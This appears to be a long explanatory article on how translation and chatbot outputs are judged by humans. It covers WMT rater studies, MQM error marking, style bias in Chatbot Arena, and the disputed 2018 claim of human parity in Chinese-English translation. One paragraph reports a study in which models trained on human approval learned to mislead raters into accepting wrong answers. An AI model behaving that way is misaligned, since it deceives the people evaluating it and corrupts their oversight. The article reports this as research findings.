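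In WMT's official 2025 ratings for Japanese, the human translation came first. In a new test, it came fifth when raters saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three. The new test left out the literary texts, which may explain part of the change, but a few points separated the best entries in both cases.

Lower costs could make human evaluation more common. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) found that 55 of 82 papers on translation systems from major 2025 conferences reported no human evaluation. For WMT26, raters marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems, according to *In the Blind* (2026).

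### What professional translators saw in the 2020 systems

*Experts, Errors, and Context* gave the main evidence for moving away from crowd workers. Freitag and colleagues at Google took ten translations of each of two WMT 2020 test sets, one with 1,418 English segments translated into German and the other with 2,000 Chinese segments translated into English. People had written three of the German translations, including a free paraphrase of an existing reference, and two of the English ones.

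For each language pair, six professional translators marked errors under MQM with the whole document in view. Each segment received ratings from three of them, and each translator rated all ten translations of every document they received. Six other professionals scored the same translations from 0 to 6 without marking errors. Crowd workers, 276 for German and 70 for English, used the same 0–6 scale, but each segment received only one rating. The team compared these results with WMT's original Direct Assessment scores, which came from researchers and translators for German and from crowd workers for English. The table shows how some of the translations ranked.

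| Translation | WMT's raters | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM | MQM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German: human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| German: human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| German: human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| German: Tohoku | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.02 |
| German: OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2.25 |
| English: human A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.43 |
| English: human B | 9 of 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3.62 |
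| English: VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5.03 |
| English: THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.34 |
| English: DiDi | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5.48 |

Both groups of professionals put every human translation above every machine translation. WMT's crowd workers had rated only one human translation from Chinese and ranked it last, and their ranking of all the entries correlated negatively with the MQM ranking. WMT's German raters had also ranked the paraphrase last. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source.

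Changing the raters seems to have mattered more than changing the protocol. Professionals who gave only a score from 0 to 6 ranked the translations almost exactly as the MQM raters did, while crowd workers using the same scale did not. The MQM raters also marked the types of error that led to the ranking. Machine translations into German had more than four times as many penalty points for mistranslation as the two standard human translations. The human translators did worse on additions, probably because they sometimes inserted words to make the text flow.

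Treating the professionals' ratings as correct is a choice. Agreement between two separate groups supports it, but both groups had similar training and may share tastes that ordinary readers lack. The professionals also differed in strictness. For Chinese to English, the average MQM score per rater ranged from 3.50 to 6.27, a wider gap than between the best human translation and the worst machine translation. The comparison between systems was still fair because each rater judged all ten versions of the same documents.

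Judged against the MQM scores, almost every automatic metric ranked the machine translations more accurately than WMT's human raters had. Even chrF, which simply counts matching character sequences, had a Kendall correlation of 0.8 with the experts for German. These rankings covered only seven or eight machine translations per language pair, however. The metrics were also bad at comparing machine translations with human ones, because they did not rank the human translations as highly as the experts did. When human translations were included, the metrics' average correlation with the experts fell from 0.64 to 0.12 for German and from 0.44 to 0.16 for Chinese to English.

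### What agreement between raters can show

At WMT25, most raters were professional translators, linguists or screened bilingual speakers. Kocmi and colleagues had all the raters for a language pair score the same set of translations, then calculated the correlation between each pair of raters' scores. The last column gives the range of average scores among the entries people rated, including the human reference.

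| From English into | Correlation | Raters | Seconds per segment | Average scores of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 0.96 | 3 | 40 | 0.9–78.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 0.85 | 4 | 97 | 1.7–94.9 |
| Icelandic | 0.69 | 5 | 62 | 10.5–87.5 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 2 | 23 | 79.8–90.3 |
| Italian | 0.51 | 7 | 101 | 53.4–79.4 |
| Japanese | 0.28 | 40 | 89 | 67.8–89.2 |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 39 | 96 | 70.5–88.4 |
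| Maasai | 0.17 | 4 | 57 | 0.5–9.8 |

The correlation depends on how much the translations differ in quality as well as on how carefully people rate them. If each rating is the true quality plus an independent random error, the expected correlation between two raters is

*r* = σ<sub>q</sub>² / (σ<sub>q</sub>² + σ<sub>e</sub>²),

where σ<sub>q</sub> is the standard deviation of quality across translations and σ<sub>e</sub> that of the error. With an error of 6 points, *r* is 0.96 if quality has a standard deviation of 30 points and 0.23 if it has one of 3.3. Equally careful raters could therefore produce both the Arabic and the Chinese figures.

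For Egyptian Arabic, the 0.96 largely reflects the raters' shared rejection of Modern Standard Arabic and doesn't show whether they could agree on the better of two good Egyptian translations. For Maasai, every average was below 10, so a low correlation was likely however careful the raters were. Even the human reference scored only 9.6. Either the professional translation was nearly unusable or the raters applied a standard it could not meet, and we can't tell which from their agreement with each other.

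A ranking of systems can still be useful when raters disagree about single translations, because averaging many ratings reduces random error. Each Japanese entry received 378 ratings. If a single rating has a random error of 20 points, the average of 378 has an error of about 1 point. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share, though.

High agreement doesn't prove that raters were careful. The two Ukrainian raters agreed with each other more than the Italian raters did, but they spent an average of 23 seconds on each segment of roughly 100 words, a quarter of the time the Italian raters took. They may have saved time by not rereading a source text they already knew, or they may have skimmed and noticed the same obvious errors.

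Kocmi and colleagues found clearer problems in the Serbian ratings, where the correlation was a moderate 0.57. Raters had left some non-existent words unmarked and marked correct passages as errors. When a system used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, they sometimes highlighted every word and gave scores anywhere from 10 to 90. A translation researcher then re-rated 40 documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed in first place, but two systems that used the Latin alphabet may have deserved better scores.

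More skilled raters also mark more errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled professional translators marked 90 percent of the errors that WMT's ESA raters found, while the WMT raters marked only 21 percent of the errors that the professionals found. Part of this difference could come from the professionals marking more text, since a rater who highlighted everything would cover every error that anyone else marked. Still, the result suggests that one pass by an ordinary WMT rater misses many errors.

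### Second looks and models as raters

A second pass catches some of the errors that the first missed. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators corrected existing MQM marks without being told who had made them.

| Percent of earlier marks, English to German | Rater's own marks | Another rater's | A program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 83 | 67 | 48 |
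| Changed | 6 | 12 | 28 |
| Deleted | 10 | 21 | 25 |
| New errors added | 41 | 55 | 202 |

When raters reviewed their own work, they marked 41 new errors for every 100 they had marked the first time, so the first pass was clearly incomplete. Two raters working separately ranked pairs of German translations the same way 57 percent of the time, counting ties. Agreement rose to about 65 percent between two sets of marks that had each gone through a second pass and had no rater in common.

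Human ratings also improved, and took slightly less time, when raters started from a program's error marks instead of an unmarked translation. But raters may accept the program's marks without checking them. To test this, Riley and colleagues added marks for major errors that didn't exist to one document per language pair. Raters left 13 percent of these false marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 25 percent for English to German, where one rater left 79 percent. A team that uses this method should also add false marks, to identify raters who leave most of them unchanged.

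Models still do worse than professionals at marking errors. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared four language models with human MQM raters on WMT's 2023 data. Two people's marks overlapped with an F1 of 0.51, while a model's marks overlapped with a person's at 0.39 to 0.44. For minor errors, people reached 0.33 and the models no more than 0.17. Minor errors matter more as systems improve, because good translations often differ mainly in these. People were poor at recognising a perfect translation, with an F1 of 0.10 for segments without errors.

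Models can still be more useful than people for some purposes because they are more consistent. When Cohere's translation team trained a model to find errors, training only on errors marked by people barely improved it. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the human annotations were too inconsistent, and used annotations from a strong LLM judge instead. A model trained this way may also learn to miss the errors that the judge misses.

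### Voters and experts as judges of frontier models

Chatbot Arena works much like WMT's relative ranking, except that users ask the questions and choose between only two answers, from unnamed models. The operators turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the probability that model A beats model B from their strengths *a* and *b*. In 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who helped run the site, added style to the formula in *Does Style Matter?*:

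P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp[−(*a* − *b* + *w d*)]).

Here *d* is the difference in a feature such as length, measured in standard deviations, and *w* is the feature's effect on voters. For length, *w* was 0.249, so an answer one standard deviation longer would beat one from an equally strong model about 56 percent of the time. The effects of lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold type (0.019) were much smaller. When the researchers corrected for style, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

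Voters may prefer long answers because they can be more complete. The formula cannot separate this from a liking for length itself, so the corrected ranking may place models too low when their extra words are useful. Experts could help tell the two apart by judging the content of long and short answers, much as the professionals in Freitag and colleagues' study showed that the German paraphrase was better than its last place suggested.

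Lay raters are least reliable when an answer contains errors they cannot see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After the models were trained on human approval, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1% on a reading test and 18.3% on a programming test, although the models were no better at the tasks. Adding more raters of the same kind would not have corrected this.

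Developers therefore use experts in some fields. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of health advice, OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for good and bad answers, each worth positive or negative points. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and a program adds up the points. As in MQM, anyone can see which faults lowered a score and dispute them. But the criteria miss any fault the physicians did not foresee.

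There is also a good case for lay raters. They resemble the people who use these systems, and in the Arena they ask questions they want answered. A specialist may penalise faults that don't matter to the user, as the Oak Ridge scientists' satisfaction with rough machine translations suggests. Lay votes can also be accurate. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues had experts check facts and judge a sample of the site's comparisons. Users agreed with the experts in 72 to 83 percent of cases, and the experts agreed with each other in 79 to 90 percent. However, those comparisons set GPT-4 Turbo against much weaker models, so the better answer was often easier to recognise than it would be between two of today's leading models.

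Users are the best judges of whether an answer is clear, pleasant to read and relevant to what they asked, but they cannot reliably find errors outside their knowledge, even when those errors matter to them. A reader who knows no German would probably like a fluent translation that wrongly reports that a committee approved a budget, but would still want to know that the committee had not approved it.

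## The 2018 claim that machines matched human translators

Human ratings are hardest to interpret when a machine's score comes close to a person's, because the remaining errors are few and easy to overlook. Google reported such scores for a new system in 2016. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had matched professional translators. Three groups of researchers then re-examined Microsoft's translations, and the resulting dispute changed how WMT compares machines with people.

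### How Google measured the gap

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) described a neural network that outperformed the program then behind Google Translate, which pieced translations together from stored phrases. They used human ratings as well as BLEU to evaluate it. Further training to maximise BLEU raised their English-to-French score from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating fell from 4.46 to 4.44.

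For the main comparison, people fluent in both languages scored translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). In each direction they rated 500 sentences drawn at random from Wikipedia and news sites. They saw the old system's translation, the new system's and a person's side by side. If *O*, *N* and *H* are the average scores of the three, the reported improvement is

(*N* − *O*)/(*H* − *O*),

the share of the gap between the old system and the human translators that the new system closed. The table gives four of the six directions, with a last column that measures the same gain against a perfect score of 6.

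| Direction | Old system | New system | Human | Gap to human closed | Gap to 6 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 87% | 49% |
| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 58% | 28% |
| French to English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 83% | 31% |
| Chinese to English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 60% | 25% |

Wu and colleagues summarised these results as a 60 percent reduction in translation errors, although they had not counted errors. The figure also depends on the quality of the human translations. The people who translated from Chinese averaged only 4.636, so the new system needed a smaller improvement to match them than if they had scored higher.

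The team itself warned that the sentences were relatively simple and lacked context, and that the raters did not always understand them well enough to judge. It therefore concluded only that the system approached the accuracy of average bilingual translators on some of the test sets, a more modest claim than the subtitle, "Bridging the Gap between Human and Machine Translation".

### Microsoft's definition and its test

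Two years later, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, claimed to have matched human translators on one task. Under their definition, a machine reaches human parity if people's scores for its translations of a test set do not differ significantly from their scores for the corresponding human translations. They added that parity does not make the machine better than people or free of errors. It holds only for one test set and one set of human translations, and they did not claim that the result would carry over to other languages or subjects.

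The test set was the 2,001 Chinese news sentences from WMT 2017. Microsoft entered three systems, each of which selected from the outputs of several neural networks. For comparison, a translation company supplied two English versions, one that its translators wrote from scratch and one that people made by correcting Google Translate's output. The team also included WMT's reference translation, which it knew contained errors.

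Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one translation at a time, in random order, and scored from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The team included deliberately damaged translations to catch careless raters. It ran six rounds of rating with 15 raters each. The main result combined three rounds that used the same sample of sentences, and the other three rounds used new samples.

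| Translation | Average score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's best system | 69.0 | 0.237 |
| Human, from scratch | 68.5 | 0.220 |
| Human correction of Google Translate | 67.3 | 0.141 |
| Sogou, the best system at WMT 2017 | 62.3 | −0.094 |
| WMT's human reference | 62.1 | −0.115 |
| Microsoft's online service | 56.0 | −0.398 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 | −0.468 |

The first two scores did not differ significantly, so the system met the definition. It also scored significantly higher than the corrected translation and WMT's reference.

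In five of the six separate rounds, however, the human translation from scratch had a higher standardised score than all three Microsoft systems, though never significantly. On the three new samples, it led the best system by 0.4 to 2.1 points. Hassan and colleagues left these samples out of the combined result because different raters had scored different sentences, which makes standardised scores harder to merge. The reason is sound, but leaving them out meant that the headline result came from the sample on which the machine did best.

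### Source texts that were already translations

Only half of the Chinese sentences came from Chinese newspapers. WMT's organisers took the other half from English articles and paid translators to put it into Chinese, which let them use one test set in both directions. For that half, Microsoft's system and its human competitors were translating English news back into English.

Translated text tends to be simpler, more explicit and more conventional than text originally written in the same language, and researchers call these traits translationese. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) compared the half of the test originally written in Chinese with the half translated into Chinese from English, dividing the number of different words in each by the total number of words. In samples of about 22,270 words each, the ratio was 13 percent higher for the Chinese originals,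 so their vocabulary was more varied. The translated half contains fewer rare words and unusual phrasings for a machine to translate. Translators also tend to follow the structure of their source, so that half probably kept some English word order, which a fairly literal translation could restore.

A human translator gains less than a machine does from simple source text, and may be confused when that text is itself a bad translation. One English article began "An open, industrial loft in DTLA gets a cozy makeover" (DTLA is downtown Los Angeles). The Chinese version was ungrammatical, and Microsoft's human translator rendered it as "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA", while the machine wrote "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover". The machine won this comparison fairly, but few people ordinarily need a machine to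 translate a poor Chinese version of an English article back into English.

*Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2020) splits the ratings behind Microsoft's main result by the original language of each sentence.

| | First written in Chinese (92 sentences) | Translated from English (89 sentences) | All 181 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, from scratch | 67.1 | 70.0 | 68.5 |
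| Microsoft's best system | 64.3 | 73.8 | 69.0 |

The tie was an average of two opposite results. Raters preferred the human translations by 2.8 points for news originally written in Chinese, and the machine's by 3.8 points for news that had been translated into Chinese. Toral and colleagues analysed the ratings from Microsoft's other samples as well, allowing for sentence length and differences between raters. They found that the human translations were significantly better when only the Chinese originals were counted.

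The same effect appears in other languages. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2019), an earlier version of their study, compared the two halves of the test sets from WMT 2017 and 2018. Nearly every system received higher human ratings on the translated half. The average rise was 1.7 points for Russian to English, 3.6 for Chinese to English and 18 for English to Latvian. BLEU scores rose for some languages and fell for others, so a developer who used only BLEU would have missed the pattern. Rankings could also change between halves. For Turkish to English in 2018, systems' BLEU scores on the two halves had a correlation of only 0.11.

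*The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (Zhang and Toral, 2019) found that using already translated text as test input inflated human ratings of machine translation across 17 translation directions. The effect was smaller in directions where the best systems translated well. That may be why it was modest for Chinese to English, but a few points are enough to turn a lead for human translators into a tie.

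### Sentences without their documents

Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, and raters judged the sentences separately too. A human translator reads the whole article and keeps its names and terms consistent. Raters who see only one sentence cannot judge that consistency.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk tested how much this mattered in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018). They recruited professional translators with an average of nearly 14 years' experience, and used only articles first written in Chinese. Each rater compared Microsoft's human translation with its best machine translation, sometimes as isolated sentences and sometimes as complete articles. Some raters had been given sentences from articles they also judged, so the team excluded those raters' sentence ratings. Four raters saw the Chinese and chose the version that expressed its meaning better.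 Others saw only the two translations and chose the better English. The table shows their choices in percent.

| Question | Unit | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Sentence | 49.5 | 9.1 | 41.4 |
| Meaning | Document | 37.0 | 11.0 | 52.0 |
| English | Sentence | 31.7 | 17.3 | 51.0 |
| English | Document | 22.0 | 28.5 | 49.5 |

When judging meaning, the professionals, like Microsoft's crowd workers, had no significant preference between human and machine translations of isolated sentences, but they significantly preferred the human translations of whole articles. Excluding ties, they chose the human translation 46 percent of the time for sentences and 58 percent of the time for articles. A rise that large would be unlikely by chance if all the ratings were independent, but they were not quite independent because several people rated the same articles.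 Agreement between raters was also low, and one of the four slightly preferred the machine's translations of the articles.

Raters could now see inconsistencies like the one in an article about a new phone app. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A reader of the whole article might think it was about three products, but a rater who saw only the sentence with "WeChat Move" would have little reason to object.

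The results also depended on what raters were asked. Those who judged only the fluency of the English preferred the human translation even when comparing single sentences. Microsoft had asked its raters only about accuracy, so it had not measured fluency, where its system was furthest behind. Läubli and colleagues had expected the opposite, since fluency was supposed to be the main strength of neural systems. They suggest that native Chinese speakers, who made up most of the raters judging meaning, may have been more forgiving of literal English.

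### What non-experts overlooked

Toral and colleagues compared the rankings of two professional translators with those of three bilingual researchers who had no training in translation. All five saw the sentences in their original order, with the neighbouring Chinese sentences in view, and ranked the human, Microsoft and Google Translate versions of each. A statistical model then turned the rankings into scores. The results for texts first written in Chinese were as follows.

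| | Professionals | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human, from scratch | 2.247 | 1.324 |
| Microsoft's best system | 1.197 | 0.940 |
| Google Translate | −3.461 | −2.268 |

The professionals put the human translation significantly ahead of Microsoft's. The non-experts also preferred the human translation, but by a smaller margin that was not significant. The professionals agreed with each other more, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.25, against 0.13 for the non-experts.

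Raters who miss or forgive errors see less difference between any two translations, and under Microsoft's definition a tie counts as success for the machine. Such raters do not necessarily favour the machine on any one sentence. In the loft example, the human translation was the faulty one, and both professionals marked it as worse, while one of the three non-experts called it a tie.

Five people are too few to show that experts and non-experts generally differ. All three non-experts were native Chinese speakers, while one of the professionals was a native English speaker, so the gap may partly reflect first languages. Freitag and colleagues' later study had many more raters and is stronger evidence that crowd workers undervalue good human translations.

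### Why a small sample favours a tie

Hassan and colleagues reported at least 1,827 ratings per system in their main evaluation. Graham and colleagues found that, excluding the quality checks, these ratings covered only 181 different sentences, each rated about nine times. Extra ratings of a sentence reduce the effect of moody or careless raters, but they don't show how the system handles other sentences.

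If people truly score the human translations *d* points higher than the machine's, and the difference has a standard deviation of *s* points across sentences, the power of a test with *n* sentences (its chance of detecting the difference) is approximately

Φ(*d*√*n*/*s* − 1.96),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. If the human lead is 3 points and *s* is 20, then with 92 sentences, the number of Chinese originals in Microsoft's sample, the expression inside the brackets is 3 × 9.59/20 − 1.96 = −0.52, and the power is 30 percent. The experiment would miss the human lead 70 percent of the time, and each miss would count as parity. A team could improve its chances further by using fewer sentences or less consistent raters.

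An equivalence test removes this advantage by making the team show that the difference is small. Before collecting any ratings, the team chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. It then calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval extends 1.645 × *s*/√*n* points either side of the measured difference. With *s* still at 20, the two procedures compare as follows.

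| Different sentences | Chance of missing a 3-point human lead | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | 70% | ± 3.4 points |
| 181 | 48% | ± 2.4 points |
| 385 | 16% | ± 1.7 points |
| 1,500 | under 0.1% | ± 0.8 points |

With an equivalence margin of 2 points, a sample of 92 or 181 sentences is too small to establish equivalence, even if the two average scores are identical. A sample of 1,500 sentences could establish it if the measured difference were no more than about 1.1 points. On the Chinese originals in Microsoft's sample, the human translations scored 2.8 points higher, and under the same assumption the interval runs from −0.6 to 6.2. Those ratings are consistent with no difference or with a human lead of 6 points.

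Under Microsoft's definition, a machine could also fall short of parity even if no reader could tell its translations from a professional's. With tens of thousands of sentences, a difference of a fifth of a point could be statistically significant. Choosing a margin avoids both problems, but someone has to justify it, for example by finding the smallest difference that affects readers. Läubli and colleagues noted in 2018 that the word "parity" suggests evidence of equivalence, which the definition did not require.

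Graham and colleagues repeated the evaluation on texts first written in Chinese to find out whether a larger sample would change the result. They did a power calculation based on how often the human version had outscored the machine's in Microsoft's data, and found that they needed at least 385 different sentences. They collected ratings of about 900. Crowd workers scored each sentence in the context of its article, and the team kept only the half of the ratings from workers who passed its quality checks. The human translation averaged 80.3 and Microsoft's system 76.5, a significant difference.

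The same workers then scored each article as a whole. The human translations led by about as much, 78.9 to 76.0, but with only about 110 articles the lead was not statistically significant. Under Microsoft's definition, the machine therefore reached parity on the second set of scores but not on the first, even though the translations and raters were the same. The result also qualifies the case for professional raters, because crowd workers did find the human lead once they had context and enough original sentences.

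### Counting the errors on both sides

Microsoft's team had checked 500 of its system's translations and found incorrect words in 7.6 percent of them, but it did not check the human translations in the same way. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation*, a joint paper by members of the Läubli and Toral teams and others, compared errors in both. One of the researchers, a bilingual native speaker, marked errors in three translations of 150 sentences without knowing who or what had produced each one. The three were Microsoft's human translation, its machine translation and a second human translation from another company. Each figure below is the number of sentences with at least one error of that kind.

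| | First human | Second human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| Missing word | 37 | 69 | 56 |
| Wrong name | 16 | 19 | 30 |
| Wrong word order | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| Any error | 81 | 103 | 118 |

Counting each kind of error once per sentence, the two human translators made 129 and 177 errors and the machine made 237, significantly more than either person. But this annotator found incorrect words in 57 percent of the machine's sentences, about seven times Microsoft's figure for the same system. The sentences were different, but most of that gap must come from how strictly the annotators marked. A machine's error rate therefore means little unless the same person has marked human work to the same standard.

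The second human translation shows how much a claim of parity depends on which human translation the machine is compared with. The company that produced it had edited it heavily for smooth English, removing details such as the word "recently" in a report of meetings between Apple and a Chinese retailer. Professional raters who compared whole articles preferred its English to the machine's by 61 to 18 percent. On accuracy, its lead over the machine, 50 to 41 percent, was not significant, and raters preferred the first human translation to the second by 64 to 27 percent. If Microsoft had used the second translation as its standard, even a test of accuracy on whole documents could have ended in a tie.

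The paper recommends using professional raters, evaluating whole documents, judging fluency and adequacy separately, choosing texts originally written in the source language, and avoiding reference translations that have been heavily edited for style. It acknowledges that its experiments covered one language direction and one kind of text, and used only a few raters.

### What survived the criticism

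None of the reanalyses disputed that Microsoft had built a much better system. It beat the previous year's best system by nearly 7 points and the two online services by 13 or more, and Toral and colleagues' raters also placed it far above Google Translate. In Graham and colleagues' larger test it scored 76.5, against 76.6 for Google output that people had corrected, though this was a weaker standard than human translation from scratch.

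Hassan and colleagues also let others check their claim by stating a testable definition, describing their safeguards, and publishing the translations and individual ratings. Most of the faults were standard practice at the time. WMT also used translated source texts, isolated sentences and crowd workers. In 2018 its raters scored a Czech system significantly above the human reference, though its organisers warned against calling that parity.

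In 2019 WMT switched to original source texts and gave raters access to the rest of the document. The same Czech system then scored significantly below the human translation. The texts and the translators had changed as well, so the new procedure may not account for the whole reversal. Graham and colleagues concluded only that this system had not reached parity on this test, which leaves open whether a later one could.

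### What a claim of parity must show

The faults in the 2018 evaluation are not peculiar to translation. Anyone who claims that a machine matches people at a task, whether translating news, repairing software or reading scans, should meet these conditions:

- State the task, the material and the people in the comparison, and claim nothing beyond them.
- Use tasks in the form in which they arise in real work. Tasks that someone has adapted, simplified or worked backwards from a known answer may be easier for the machine.
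- Check that the human work is good, and say who did it, with how much time and what tools.
- Let the judges see the whole piece of work, including anything needed to notice that its parts contradict each other.
- Choose judges who can recognise the errors that matter, and don't tell them which work is the machine's.
- Measure each important quality separately, so that a tie on one cannot hide a deficit on another.
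- Report results for different kinds of task as well as the average, because a lead on one kind can cancel a deficit on another.
- Decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and test enough different tasks to rule out a difference of that size. Repeated judgements of the same task do not count as new tasks.
- Publish the work and the individual judgements, so that others can repeat the analysis.

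## What counts as the human standard

The same machine can outperform one human translator and fall short of another. In the error count that followed Microsoft's 2018 claim, the two human translations had such different totals that a machine could have scored between them. An evaluator could also take the human standard from a bilingual student, a professional on a tight deadline, or a professional whose translation a second professional has reviewed.

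The standard is higher still when a publisher orders several translations and keeps the best one. Suppose a machine and three translators are equally good on average, and the quality of their versions of a text varies independently, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Over many texts, the machine ties with any one translator. But the best of the three human versions is on average 8.5 points better than the machine's, and the machine writes the best of the four versions only a quarter of the time.

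WMT has usually compared machines with a single professional translation from an agency. Claims of human parity since 2018 mostly concern that standard.

### "Super-human" translation and its critics

The organisers of WMT 2019 wrote that "Facebook-FAIR achieves super-human translation performance" from English to German, and that several other systems had tied with people. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance*, Toral (2020) pointed out that the raters saw little context and had limited skill in translation, and that some worked from a reference translation. He tested the claims for three translation directions in a new evaluation that addressed these faults, and only parity for English to German held up. But in a study by Freitag and colleagues using the next year's texts, professional raters placed every human translation into German above every machine translation.

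Popel, Tomkova and colleagues (2020) made a more specific claim in *Transforming Machine Translation* about their system CUBBITT, the Czech system that had outscored the human reference at WMT 2018. Judges compared its English-to-Czech news translations with an agency's, in context and without knowing which was which. CUBBITT preserved the meaning significantly better, but the agency's Czech was more fluent. The team concluded that such systems might replace people "where conservation of meaning is the primary aim."

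*On “Human Parity” and “Super Human Performance” in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Poibeau, 2022) objects to both terms in its title. Researchers borrowed "super-human" from games such as Go, where the rules determine who has won. A text has no single correct translation, and two versions without clear mistakes are hard to rank. Reports of a claim also tend to omit its conditions. Hassan and colleagues limited their claim to one test set, but a TechRadar headline said that Microsoft's AI "translates Chinese-to-English as well as a human translator".

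One of his examples shows that a system could beat an agency on Czech news and still be unfit for Czech contracts. In 2019, researchers tested systems on translating audit reports and agreements from English to Czech. They judged the syntax and overall clarity of the translated audit reports to be at least as good as the human reference's. But they called the translations of agreements "practically useless", because no system translated the terms defined in each document consistently.

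Poibeau also complains that such claims hide human work. When a machine translated the textbook *Deep Learning* into French, the press reported that the job had taken twelve hours. But people had spent about three months preparing the experiment, including translating 200 technical terms by hand, and then ten weeks revising the result.

Some of his other arguments are now out of date. He wrote that machine translation had not reached human parity in any language pair, and that its output stayed literal partly because most systems worked one sentence at a time. By 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 translated more than 95 percent of WMT's material as whole documents. But his objection to "super-human" does not depend on how good the systems are, because a system can get a higher average rating than one agency's translation without translating better than any person could.

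### Machines and human references at WMT25

The WMT25 organisers avoided most of the faults of the 2018 evaluation. They used texts first written in the source language, showed raters whole passages in context, and had them mark errors before scoring. They also selected much of the material for its difficulty.

Kocmi and colleagues put Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs, comparing it only with other machines. In four of those 14, the human reference was the only translation ranked above it. Human references were available for 15 pairs and reached the top group in six. Of those 15 pairs, Gemini ranked above the reference in eight, level with it in two and below it in five.

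| Language pair | Human reference | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rank of human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 9–11 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 9–12 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 6 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 3–4 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 5–8 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | 4–6 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 2–3 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 2 |
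| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 83.8 | 11–13 |
| English to Korean (MQM) | −1.9 | −2.7 | 1–3 |
| Japanese to Chinese (MQM) | −3.5 | −4.4 | 1 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 1 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 1 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 1 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | 1 |

Scores run from 0 to 100, except in the two MQM rows, where they are error penalties and a score nearer 0 is better.

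The eight language pairs in which Gemini ranked higher are better evidence than Microsoft's 2018 tie, because a small sample or careless raters rarely produce a significant lead. The Korean and Chinese ties have the same weakness as Microsoft's, because the organisers did not set a margin for equivalence beforehand.

Machine translation can reach parity with the human reference and still be poor, as it did for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. Gemini had the best machine score, an average of 11.5 out of 100 over the four kinds of text, or 9.8 over all segments. The human reference scored slightly lower, so Maasai counts as one of the language pairs in which a machine surpassed a person. But Kocmi and colleagues call the quality largely unusable, and many systems wrote Swahili instead of Maasai.

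Quality also varies with the kind of text. From English to Russian, the best system averaged 94.8 on fiction and 77.0 on speech, where most systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained errors. The fiction score may be misleading. The organisers did not select the stories for difficulty, and they warn that raters looking for errors may give a high score to a correct translation that loses the author's voice.

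### How good the references were, and who judged them

Different sponsors paid several agencies to produce the references, which the organisers say may explain some of the variation between languages. The translators were professionals, but their work may not have been checked as carefully as a sworn translation or a published novel would be. The human reference had one of its worst results in Russian, and two LLM judges also gave the Russian reference a lower average score than the reference for any other language they graded. Gemini's 13-point lead in Russian may partly reflect a weak reference.

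Kocmi and colleagues add that the low ranking of human translations could reflect the raters' preferences in style and vocabulary. The results do differ by type of rater.

| Raters | Pairs with a human reference | Human reference in the top group |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators or linguists | 6 | 5 |
| Screened bilingual speakers hired by Toloka AI | 6 | 1 |
| Linguists, annotators, researchers and students at Charles University | 3 | 0 |

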